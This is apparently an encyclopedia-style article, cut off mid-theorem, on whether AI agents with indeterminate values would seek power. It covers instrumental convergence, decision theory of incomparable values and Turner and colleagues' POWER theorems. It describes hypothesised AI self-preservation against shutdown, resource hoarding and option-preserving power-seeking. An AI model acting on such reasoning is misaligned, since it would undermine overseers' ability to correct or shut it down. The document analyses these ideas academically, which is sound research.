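# Power-seeking by AI agents whose final values are left open

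## The argument that open values lead to power-seeking

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour that gains or keeps the means to influence later events, such as money, computing hardware, continued operation and a wide choice of further actions. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, because it helps with almost any goal. Their arguments usually assume that the system has one definite goal, which human observers do not know. However, there may be several acceptable ways to spell out what people value, and no fact that makes one of them right. A designer might therefore build an agent that works from all of them at once instead of picking one. But an agent whose final values leave many choices open might still gather resources and preserve its options, because nothing else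 decides between those choices.

### States, policies and reward functions

Most of the formal work describes an agent using a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, a state would record where the player and the ghosts are and which dots remain, and the actions would be joystick moves. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. A reward function assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for better states.

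An agent that follows a policy passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects the reward of each. The value of the policy is the expected total, with later rewards usually counting for less:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy has a higher value from any state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) begins with the model without its reward function. This reduced model describes only what the agent can do. The argument about open values depends on being able to hold it fixed and ask how many of the possible reward functions make a given action best.

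A decision tree is simpler for a problem that ends after a few choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses trees in which some branch points are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in a final outcome. A function that assigns numbers to final outcomes is usually called a utility function, and it serves the same purpose as a reward function.

### Where instrumental convergence comes from

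An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that remain unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot built to play chess. In a talk on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent that. More space, time, matter and free energy also help with almost any goal, including chess. The robot therefore has reason to seek survival and resources even if nobody designed it to value them for their own sake. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put the point about resources as a conditional, saying that if the goal is good chess,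 and more resources make for better chess, then the system should try to get more resources. The argument assumes both that the system has a goal and that more resources would help achieve it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the name "instrumental convergence". Bostrom argues that some things would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He found Omohundro's word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

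How far these reasons extend depends on how hard resources are to acquire and use. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, with each check adding a little less certainty than the last. If the agent gives up nothing to get more resources and has nothing better to do, it never has reason to stop. But an agent that can't easily acquire or use resources may find them not worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that its competitors already hold everything within reach. Some goals also gain little from resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write in *Artificial Intelligence* that money would help a system that aims to prove theorems, since it could pay for research assistants or computing time. Money would be much less useful to a system whose goal is to do nothing.

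Bostrom offers the thesis as a way to predict the behaviour of systems whose final goals we know almost nothing about. Tarsney reads it the same way and represents our ignorance by a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent has a single utility function, but the observer doesn't know which one and so must consider many. In the argument about open values, the agent itself must consider many utility functions.

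### Values that fix only a set of functions

Suppose a mother's will directs her executor to divide her estate fairly between two daughters, one who earns well and one who is too ill to work. If "fairly" means equally, each gets half. If it means according to need, the ill daughter gets most of it. The mother used the word in its ordinary sense, was drawn to both ideas, and never chose between them. Even someone who knew her every thought could not say which she meant, because no further fact settles it. Either reading is acceptable, but one that gives the money to the executor's golf club is not.

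An admissible set captures this by containing exactly the reward functions that count as acceptable ways of making the values precise. The values are indeterminate when no fact picks out one member of the set as correct. Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. If the mother had explained herself in a sealed letter, there would be a right answer, but the executor would not know it. Bostrom remarks that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. His wording describes ignorance, though some of the cases he has in mind may well involve indeterminacy.

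Omohundro would not expect an advanced system to leave its values open. In his talk he argued that a system able to modify itself will want to clarify its goals and write them down as one utility function, since muddled preferences can leave an agent much worse off by its own standards. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy travelling in circles. An agent with a set of admissible utility functions avoids this problem if it prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Its preferences then cannot run in a circle, because no single function's ranking does. When the functions disagree about two options, the agent has no preference between them.

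### The argument

1. Human values fix only an admissible set of reward functions.
2. On many choices the members of the set disagree, so final values give no verdict.
3. For most reward functions, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal.
4. So most or all of the admissible functions favour keeping options open.
5. Where final values give no verdict, whatever the admissible functions agree on decides.
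6. So the agent preserves its options and acquires resources by default.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises. Steps 2 and 4 are consistent because they concern different choices. The functions favor different options in step 2 and mostly the same ones in step 4. Similarly, the two readings of the will differ on who gets what, but under both the executor should collect the debts owed to the estate and keep the house from falling down in the meantime. The argument needs this pattern throughout, with the functions favoring different final outcomes but the same step beforehand.

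No published work seems to state the argument in exactly this form. The closest work predates Omohundro's paper. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a utility function that would suit any organism or robot without being redesigned for each task. They proposed "empowerment", the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to its own sensors a given number of steps later. For example, an agent on an open grid might sense its position and be able to stay put or move to any of four neighbouring squares. It can reach 5 squares in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 bits for one step and log₂ 13 bits for two. If the grid also contains a box that the agent can see and push, its empowerment is higher near the box, because it can bring about more arrangements that it can tell apart.

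Klyubin and colleagues motivate the measure with advice that is close to steps 5 and 6. They suggest that someone who does not know what to do should choose whatever leads to more status, power, money and control. They intend this as a design principle for tasks where nobody has supplied a goal. In the argument above, however, the designers do supply values, as faithfully as they can, and the same behaviour is a by-product of the gaps in those values.

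The later sections assume premise 1 and test the others. Premise 2 depends on what "no verdict" means, because an agent that ranks two options as exactly equal differs from one that cannot rank them at all. The next section discusses this difference. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, and the section after that gives the exact conditions under which Turner and colleagues proved it.

A separate section on step 4 covers whether the theorems apply to an admissible set. A result about most reward functions is weak evidence about a particular few unless those few are typical, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the functions people use are not an arbitrary sample. Bales and colleagues report a similar point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that safety depends on the goals future systems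 will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. Another section on step 4 considers whether open options are worth anything to an agent whose values never get settled.

Premise 5 is one of several possible decision rules, and the section on how an agent could choose compares it with the others. The words "most or all" also raise a difficulty. The agent can act on agreement if every admissible function favours keeping options open, but if only most of them do, a defender of the premise has to explain why a majority should decide.

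The conclusion goes further than the steps before it, which concern options and, in step 6, resources. Turner and colleagues offer resource accumulation only as a conjecture that extrapolates from their results. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, goes further and denies the connection between options and resources. With desires drawn at random, he finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but no such bias towards survival or resources. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he values the time he would spend getting it more than the money. A system that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. The section on options, resources and control over people examines this step. Two more sections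 deal with the words "by default", one on designs that use open values to restrain an agent and one on what is known about trained systems.

### The fork example

The fork example is an invented case small enough to check the steps by hand. An agent has two options. If it chooses Stop, it gets outcome A and has no further choice. If it chooses Go on, it then chooses between outcomes B and C. No outcome depends on chance. The admissible set has two members, u1 and u2, each of which scores the outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

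| Outcome | How the agent reaches it | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | Go on, then choose B | 1 | 0 |
| C | Go on, then choose C | 0 | 1 |

In the will example, A is a compromise that the executor could sign today, B is equal shares, and C is division by need. The function u1 measures fairness by equality and u2 measures it by need, and no fact makes either function correct. Under both, the compromise scores a little above halfway between the worst outcome and the best.

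The table does not show whether anything happens between the first choice and the second. The daughters might agree, or a court might rule on the meaning of the word, so that only one of the two functions applies when the executor chooses between B and C. If nothing happens, the executor makes that choice with the same two conflicting functions as before.

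## What it means for final values to be indifferent

Premise 2 holds that on many choices final values give no verdict. People would ordinarily call an agent in that position indifferent, but the word covers at least five conditions:

- Global indifference: every outcome has the same value.
- A local tie: two options have exactly the same value, while other outcomes differ.
- Incomparability: neither option is better, and they are not equal either.
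- Uncertainty: there is a fact about which option is better, but the agent doesn't know it.
- Indeterminacy: there is no such fact.

A small gain in resources decides an agent's choice under only some of these conditions, so the plausibility of premise 5 depends on which of them the agent is in when its final values are left open.

### Global indifference

A globally indifferent agent has a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so every policy is optimal. More money or computing time is worth nothing to the agent, because it cannot use them to reach a better outcome.

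Tarsney excludes indifferent agents from his theorems. He requires the random draw of utility functions to be symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. In a symmetric draw, swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. In a regular draw, every region of possible functions with non-zero volume has a non-zero probability. In an almost surely non-uniform draw, functions that give all outcomes the same utility have probability zero. Tarsney adds this last requirement because a system with such a function has "in effect, no final goals" and doesn't seem to be a genuine agent. The other two requirements would not exclude it. For example, a draw that sets every utility to 0.5 half of the time, and otherwise picks each utility independently between 0 and 1, is symmetric and regular, but half of the resulting agents are indifferent between all outcomes.

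Tarsney's strongest theorem depends on non-uniformity. It compares two positions, where the larger offers every gamble over outcomes that the smaller offers, plus every slight variation on those gambles. A randomly drawn agent chooses the larger position with probability 1. To prove this, Tarsney takes the smaller position's best gamble and improves it by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which the larger position allows. For example, moving 0.01 of probability from an outcome worth 0.2 to one worth 0.9 raises the expected utility by 0.007. If every outcome is worth 0.5, the same move gains nothing. Tarsney assumes that agents break ties at random, so a globally indifferent agent would choose the larger position only half the time.

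Global indifference therefore does not support the argument, but premise 1 does not describe global indifference. On both readings of the mother's will, a solvent estate is better than a bankrupt one, so an executor guided by them has many uses for resources.

### Ties and the small-improvement test

Decision theorists usually reserve "indifferent" for exact equality. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield define two options as equal in value if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than both, and anything worse than one is worse than both. So even the smallest improvement breaks a tie. If X and Y are equal, and X with ten dollars added is better than X, then it is also better than Y. When an agent is indifferent between only some outcomes, resources therefore break the tie if they are worth anything to the agent,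 and they usually will be if other outcomes differ in value.

Exact ties are rare. If an agent's utilities are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, two given outcomes have zero probability of scoring exactly the same. For an agent with an admissible set of utility functions, two options tie only if every function in the set scores them equally, whereas premise 2 is about choices on which the functions disagree.

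Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, described a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the two are not equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the same reasoning, applied to preferences, back to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954, a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, and a discussion by Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

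The argument also works as a test for ties. If slightly improving one of two options makes it better than the other, the two may have been tied. If the improved option is clearly better than it was before but still not better than the other, they were not tied. Bales, Cohen and Handfield apply the test to a terrible choice. Your mother is gardening in a valley that is about to flood, your father is picking mushrooms below an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it gives you no reason to save your father and let your mother drown. They find the same pattern in trivial choices. If someone is torn between bowling and a picnic, a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic need not settle the choice in favour of bowling.

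Such cases often arise when a person cares about several things and has no fixed rate for trading one off against another. The fork example has this structure. Outcome B scores 1 by u1 and 0 by u2, written (1, 0), and C scores (0, 1). Suppose B comes with a sum of money worth 0.05 by both functions, so that it scores (1.05, 0.05). B is still better than C by u1 and worse by u2, so the agent still ranks neither above the other. But if two options both score (0.5, 0.5), adding the same sum to one raises it to (0.55, 0.55), which makes it better by both functions.

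The money would put B above C only if it were worth more than 1, which is the whole distance between the worst and best outcomes. In general, a bonus must exceed the largest margin by which any admissible function ranks the option below its rival. A modest bonus is enough when the functions nearly agree. For example, an option that scores (0.52, 0.48) and another that scores (0.48, 0.52) are incomparable, but adding 0.05 to the first gives (0.57, 0.53), which is higher on both functions. An agent whose admissible functions differ only slightly would therefore respond to resources much as if its options were tied.

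Even when the functions differ a lot, resources still matter to the agent. If two routes lead to the same outcome and one picks up more money on the way, every function that values money ranks that route higher. But the money doesn't settle whether to aim for B or C, and it doesn't always come with the option that keeps choices open. In the fork example, a bonus of slightly more than 0.4 on the compromise A would make A better than both B and C by both functions, and the resources would then count in favour of stopping.

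### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

If the mother did leave a sealed letter, one of the two functions is correct, and the executor can assign a probability p to its being u1. If both functions use the same scale, the expected value of B is p and that of C is 1 − p. One option has the higher expected value unless p is exactly 0.5, and any bonus breaks that tie. A bonus can also reverse a narrow lead. If p is 0.52, B leads by 0.52 to 0.48, but a bonus of 0.05 raises C to 0.53. An agent that treats its open values as uncertainty about which function is correct therefore always prefers one option or finds them tied, and resources decide both ties and close calls. It may also have a reason to keep both outcomes available until the letter is found, which a later section discusses.

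People rarely have such exact probabilities. Someone who can't tell which career is better probably still won't be able to tell after one of them gets a one-dollar raise, even if there is a fact about which is better. The small-improvement test therefore shows that the agent doesn't see the careers as exactly tied, but it doesn't show that there is no such fact. Some philosophers think that whenever options seem incomparable, they do have a ranking, though it may be hard or even impossible to know.

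In the original example there is no letter, and the values are indeterminate. This is different from incomparability, though the two are easy to confuse. If B and C are incomparable, it is false that B is better, that C is better, or that they are equal. If their ranking is indeterminate, at least some of these claims are neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares indeterminacy with baldness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and an exact count of their hairs wouldn't settle the question.

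### Vagueness, supervaluationism and parity

Supervaluationism is one way to evaluate claims of this kind using an admissible set. A claim is true if it is true on every admissible function, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "B is better than C" is true on u1 and false on u2, so it is neither true nor false. "B and C are equally good" is false on both, so it is false. "One of them is better than the other" is true on both, so it is true, although there is no fact about which one is better.

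Adding 0.05 to B changes none of these results, so a small improvement has the same effect when values are indeterminate as when they are incomparable. Yet the small-improvement argument fails on this reading, because one of its premises is that neither option is better, and on each of the two functions one of them is. Gustafsson (2013) argues more generally that the argument fails because some of the comparisons in it might be indeterminate.

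The philosopher John Broome goes further and holds that alleged cases of incomparability are all cases of vagueness. His main premise is the "collapsing principle". Applied to the two careers, it implies that law is better than music if it is false that music is better and not false that law is better. If the careers were incomparable at first, raising the lawyer's salary step by step would take us through a range of salaries at which neither career is better. Because "better" is vague, a second range would follow in which it is indeterminate whether law is better. But throughout that second range it is false that music is better and not false that law is, so the principle implies that law is better, and the range can't be indeterminate. Broome concludes that incomparability and vagueness can't exist together, and he rejects incomparability because vagueness plainly exists. The weak point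 of his argument is the collapsing principle, to which several philosophers, including Gustafsson, have found counterexamples. Gustafsson accepts that indeterminacy undermines the small-improvement argument, but he rejects Broome's case for explaining every hard comparison that way.

On the supervaluationist reading, one version of premise 5 is hard to deny. If every admissible function ranks Go on above Stop, then it is true that Go on is better. But then final values already rank the two options, and the premise adds nothing to them. It would add something only if it applied where the functions rank the options differently overall but all favor one feature, such as the money that comes with B. Supervaluationism does not support this stronger version. The money makes B better on every function, yet it is still neither true nor false that B with the money is better than C. A defender of the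 stronger version needs an additional rule that settles the choice by agreement about a single feature, and such rules belong with the decision rules compared in a later section.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, explains hard comparisons differently. She argues that besides being better, worse or equal, one thing can be "on a par" with another. In her view, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields were too different for them to be equally creative, but they can still be compared. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang claims that one small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so, working back along the series,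 Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly than the list above does, for things that stand in no positive relation at all. She thinks no choice between incomparable options can be objectively rational, whereas an agent may choose either of two options on a par and, by committing itself to one, can create a reason to stick with it. This weakens premise 5, which assumes that when final values don't settle a choice, something the functions agree on must settle it. On Chang's view, a commitment can settle it. For example, an executor who commits to equal shares doesn't need extra money to justify the choice.

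An admissible set may not be able to represent parity. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we cannot model parity by giving each option an interval of values instead of a single number. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity is closer to an admissible set. He says that one thing is better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if rationality permits preferring either one. If the admissible functions represent the permitted preferences, an agent must take the option with more resources when every function ranks it higher, and may take either option when the functions disagree.

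### Opaque sweetening

So far, a small bonus has not decided between two options when the admissible functions disagree strongly about them. The strongest argument that it sometimes should comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. He is interested in people who have no preference between two things even after a mild "sweetening" of one of them, an attitude that he says can amount to "tortured ambivalence". His puzzle offers such a person two gambles on the same fair coin. Here it is with the outcomes of the fork example and a bonus worth 0.05:

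| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value by u1 | Expected value by u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | B | C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sweetened | C with bonus | B with bonus | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the coin lands heads, the original gamble gives B and the sweetened one gives C with a bonus. If it lands tails, the original gives C and the sweetened one gives B with a bonus. The agent ranks neither outcome higher in either case, so it will not prefer what the sweetened gamble gives it, however the coin lands. Hare still concludes that one should take the sweetened gamble, because it offers the same chances of better prizes. He favours prospectism, which handles gaps in an agent's preferences by considering the coherent ways of completing them. The functions in an admissible set can serve as those completions, and the sweetened gamble scores higher on both of them.

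The main reply is that an agent may always judge gambles state by state. Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, in every state of the world, its consequences are no worse than those of any alternative. The plain gamble meets this condition, so the agent may refuse the sugar. One motivation is that you already know you won't prefer the sweetened gamble's prize once you learn how the coin fell, so it seems odd that you must prefer the sweetened gamble now.

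Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer that your preferences after learning the result are not always a guide to what you should prefer beforehand. Suppose one gamble pays a bonus on heads and an otherwise identical gamble pays the same bonus on tails. You know that you will prefer one to the other once the coin has landed, but you should be exactly indifferent before it does. They also consider why an agent might lack a preference between two outcomes, such as careers as a lawyer and as a poet, where law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. If two gambles each give an even chance of each career, and one is sweetened with a one-dollar bonus, they are equally good in terms of fulfilment and the sweetened gamble is better by a dollar in terms of money, so nothing the agent cares about gives it a reason to prefer the plain gamble overall.

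Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument uses an apple, an orange and some poison. It seems safe to assume that a person who likes apples doesn't care whether a fair coin gives her the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. The same goes for the orange and the poison. They show that she must then also be indifferent between getting the apple on heads and the orange on tails and getting the reverse. The proof assumes only that her preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two gambles, she ignores states in which they give the same result. If swapping the prizes makes no difference, swapping them and improving both makes the gamble better.

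Bales, Cohen and Handfield also suggest a stronger principle, on which a small bonus can decide in cases of a different kind. Suppose that one option gives B with the bonus for certain, and another gives plain B on heads and C on tails. The option with the bonus is better on heads and no worse on tails, and they find it tempting to say that the agent must take it. Yet u1 scores this option 1.05 against 0.5, while u2 scores it 0.05 against 0.5, so the two functions disagree. Here state-by-state reasoning gives more weight to the bonus than agreement between the functions would. Francis and Gustafsson show that a closely related principle leads to circular preferences. Take three equally likely states and three gambles:

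| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | B with bonus | C | B |
| G2 | B | B with bonus | C |
| G3 | C | B | B with bonus |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and the two are unranked in the other two states. In the same way, G2 is better than G3 in state 2, and G3 is better than G1 in state 3. But all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances.

Some philosophers take puzzles of this kind to count against incomparability itself. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show in *Share the Sugar* that, given plausible background assumptions, incomparability brings two attractive principles into conflict. One is a weak form of the Pareto principle, according to which a gamble is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The other, negative dominance, holds that one gamble can be better than another only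 if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The fork example violates negative dominance if an option counts as better whenever both functions score it higher. Outcome A scores (0.6, 0.6) and a coin flip between B and C has an expected score of (0.5, 0.5), so A is better than the flip, but it is not better than B or C. Francis and Gustafsson accept cases like this. An employee might prefer a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5, because the gamble has both a lower expected salary and less expected holiday. She need not prefer the first package to either of the others.

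For an agent that acts on the rankings all its admissible functions share, the bonus can settle the choice, but only under narrow conditions. If the coin is biased and lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the plain gamble scores (0.6, 0.4) and the sweetened one (0.45, 0.65), so the functions again rank them differently. With a bonus of 0.05, both functions rank the sweetened gamble higher only if the chance of heads is between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. The bonus settles the choice when choosing one option over the other hardly affects which of the disputed outcomes comes about. Collecting a debt before anyone has divided the estate may well meet this condition, since it adds money and barely changes the odds between equal shares and division by need. If collecting it also raised the chance of equal shares from 50 to 60 per cent, that would be a loss of 0.1 on u2, and a gain of 0.05 would not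 make up for it.

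## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Premise 3 of the argument is that, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved several results of this kind. "Options", "power" and "most" have technical meanings in these results, and the technical sense of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one.

### Options as patterns of visits

The fork example needs a little more detail before the theorems can apply to it. The agent makes its first choice in a state called the start, and chooses between B and C in a state called the junction. A, B and C are terminal states, so once the agent reaches one, it stays there forever whatever it does and collects that state's reward at every step.

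The theorems identify an option with the states the agent will visit. Each policy has a visit distribution, which gives the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the fork has three:

| Policy | Start | Junction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go on, then B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go on, then C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

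Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward of its state. If u1 gives the rewards of A, B and C, and the other two states have zero reward, Stop has a value of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, while going on to B has a value of 8.1.

F(s) is the set of all visit distributions the agent can produce from state s. A distribution is non-dominated if at least one reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than every alternative, and F_nd(s) is the set of non-dominated distributions at s. Turner and colleagues call the others dominated. For example, suppose the agent could move back and forth between B and C as well as stay in either. Alternating between them would be dominated, because staying in the better one is always at least as good.

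### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the value of an optimal policy from state s. For a single reward function, it measures how well the agent could do at one goal. POWER averages it over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the expected value over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. Rewards at later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and this sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

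Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in A has only one future, so the POWER of A is 1/2. At the junction the agent can pick the better of B and C. The chance that both rewards are below x is x², so the expected value of the better one, and therefore the POWER of the junction, is 2/3. Both figures hold at every discount rate. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average, so Go on seeks more POWER than Stop.

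This depends on A being final. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. If the agent could either stay in A or return to the start, all three outcomes would remain available after stopping, and the POWER of A would rise to about 3/4. Stop would then lead to a state with more POWER than Go on would.

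Empowerment, a measure from Klyubin and colleagues, also ranks the junction above A, at 1 bit compared with 0. But someone has to choose how many steps ahead it looks, and in a deterministic world it depends only on how many states the agent can reach at that step. Turner and colleagues compare two environments in which an agent passes through one of several states and then moves to another. In one, the first move determines the second, and in the other, the agent chooses freely both times. Empowerment is the same in both at every horizon, but POWER tends to be higher in the second.

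POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only the function that gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else, the POWER of A is 1 and the junction's is 0. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) interprets the distribution as degrees of belief about which reward function is correct. The theorems do not require this interpretation, since a distribution can put all its weight on one known function. But they do need a way to compare A with the junction without relying on one favoured distribution.

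### What "most" means

A permutation of a reward function changes which states get which rewards without changing the rewards themselves. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. Turner and colleagues write X ≥most Y if, for every reward function R,

|{R′ in the orbit of R : X(R′) > Y(R′)}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : X(R′) < Y(R′)}|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of functions in a set. In words, every orbit contains at least as many functions that put X above Y as functions that put Y above X. They define the relation for distributions over reward functions, and a single function is a special case.

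Here, "most" means that X is at least as high as Y for at least half of each orbit. The relation must hold in every orbit, so choosing unusual rewards can't break it. But an even split in every orbit would satisfy it. Each theorem rules this out by adding a condition under which the reverse relation fails, so at least one orbit has a strict majority for X. The count also gives every permutation the same weight, an assumption that a later section examines.

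In the fork, consider an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Only the state where it ends up matters, because it spends just one or two steps anywhere else. The values 0, 0.6 and 1 can go to the three outcomes in six ways:

| A | B | C | Optimal first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Go on (this is u1) |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Go on (this is u2) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Go on |
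| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Go on |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Stop |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Stop |

Go on is optimal in four cases and Stop in two. The theorems apply to permutations of the rewards over all the states, including the start and the junction. If those two states begin with a reward of 0, the full orbit has 20 members. Go on is optimal in 12 of them and Stop in 6, and they tie in the other 2, so the ratio is still two to one.

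The ratio is the same when the rewards are independent and uniform. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the action "Go on" is optimal with probability 2/3. The POWER of the junction is also 2/3, but this is a coincidence, since POWER here is an expected reward, not a probability.

### Why the larger set wins

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set. In the fork, the pairing swaps the rewards of A and B. If Stop is strictly best, A has the highest reward of the three outcomes. After the swap, B has the highest reward, so Go on is strictly best. For example, the swap turns the fifth row of the table into the first and the sixth into the third.

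The swap never turns two functions into the same one, so each function that favours Stop has its own partner that favours Go on. Functions that favour Stop therefore can't be in the majority in any orbit. The functions in the second and fourth rows have no partner that favours Stop, because C is the best outcome in both and the swap leaves C unchanged. These two functions give Go on a strict majority.

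The proof for POWER uses the same pairing, but with distributions instead of single functions. If the smaller set has the higher expected best value under one distribution, the larger set has the higher expected best value under the permuted distribution, because it contains a copy of the smaller set and may also contain something better.

### Results for every discount rate

Turner and colleagues say that one set of options "contains a copy" of another if a permutation φ turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. The permutation may only swap pairs of states or leave states in place, so applying it twice restores the original arrangement.

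Proposition 6.6 compares two states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In other words, states with more options tend to have more POWER.

In the paper's example, an agent that goes left can remain in one state or alternate between that state and a neighbour, but it can't remain in the neighbour. If it goes right, it can do the equivalent of both and also remain in the neighbouring state. The options on the right therefore contain a copy of those on the left. With uniformly distributed rewards, the state on the right has a POWER of 2/3. The POWER of the state on the left approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can spend only half its time in the neighbour even when the neighbour has the higher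 reward.

Proposition 6.9 concerns two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. Suppose the options that begin with a contain a copy of the options that begin with a′. Then a tends to seek more POWER, provided that the agent can't return to s after a′. The action a also tends to be optimal:

P(a is optimal at s, γ) ≥most P(a′ is optimal at s, γ)

For a single reward function, each probability is either 0 or 1. This part of the proposition requires that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at s. As before, an extra non-dominated option under a makes the reverse relation fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would strictly reduce the robot's options.

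Neither proposition covers the fork, because its branches have different lengths. The agent reaches A in one step but B or C in two, and no permutation of states can add a step. The difference matters when the agent is impatient. For example, there are 30 distinct ways to assign the rewards 1, 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 to the five states. With γ = 0.5, Stop is optimal in 16 of them and Go on in 14, so the "most" relation fails. If the agent also has to pass through a waiting state on the way to A, both branches take two steps. Swapping the waiting state with the junction, and A with B, then turns the only option under Stop into one of the two under Go on, and Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate.

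In the original fork, going on is still more likely to be optimal than stopping when all five rewards are independent and uniform. Stopping gives the agent A's reward at every future step. Going on is worth a weighted average of rewards, with weight 1 − γ on the junction's reward and γ on the larger of B's and C's. The probability that A's reward is less than this average is 1/2 + γ/6, which rises from 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step to 2/3 for one that weighs all future steps equally.

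### Results for average reward

Branch length does not matter for an agent that maximises average reward. Theorem 6.13 describes such an agent's options by the long-run share of time it spends in each state, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution (RSD). The fork has three RSDs: staying in A, staying in B and staying in C.

Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can produce from the same state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no state in either set also appears in a non-dominated RSD outside them. Then

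P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

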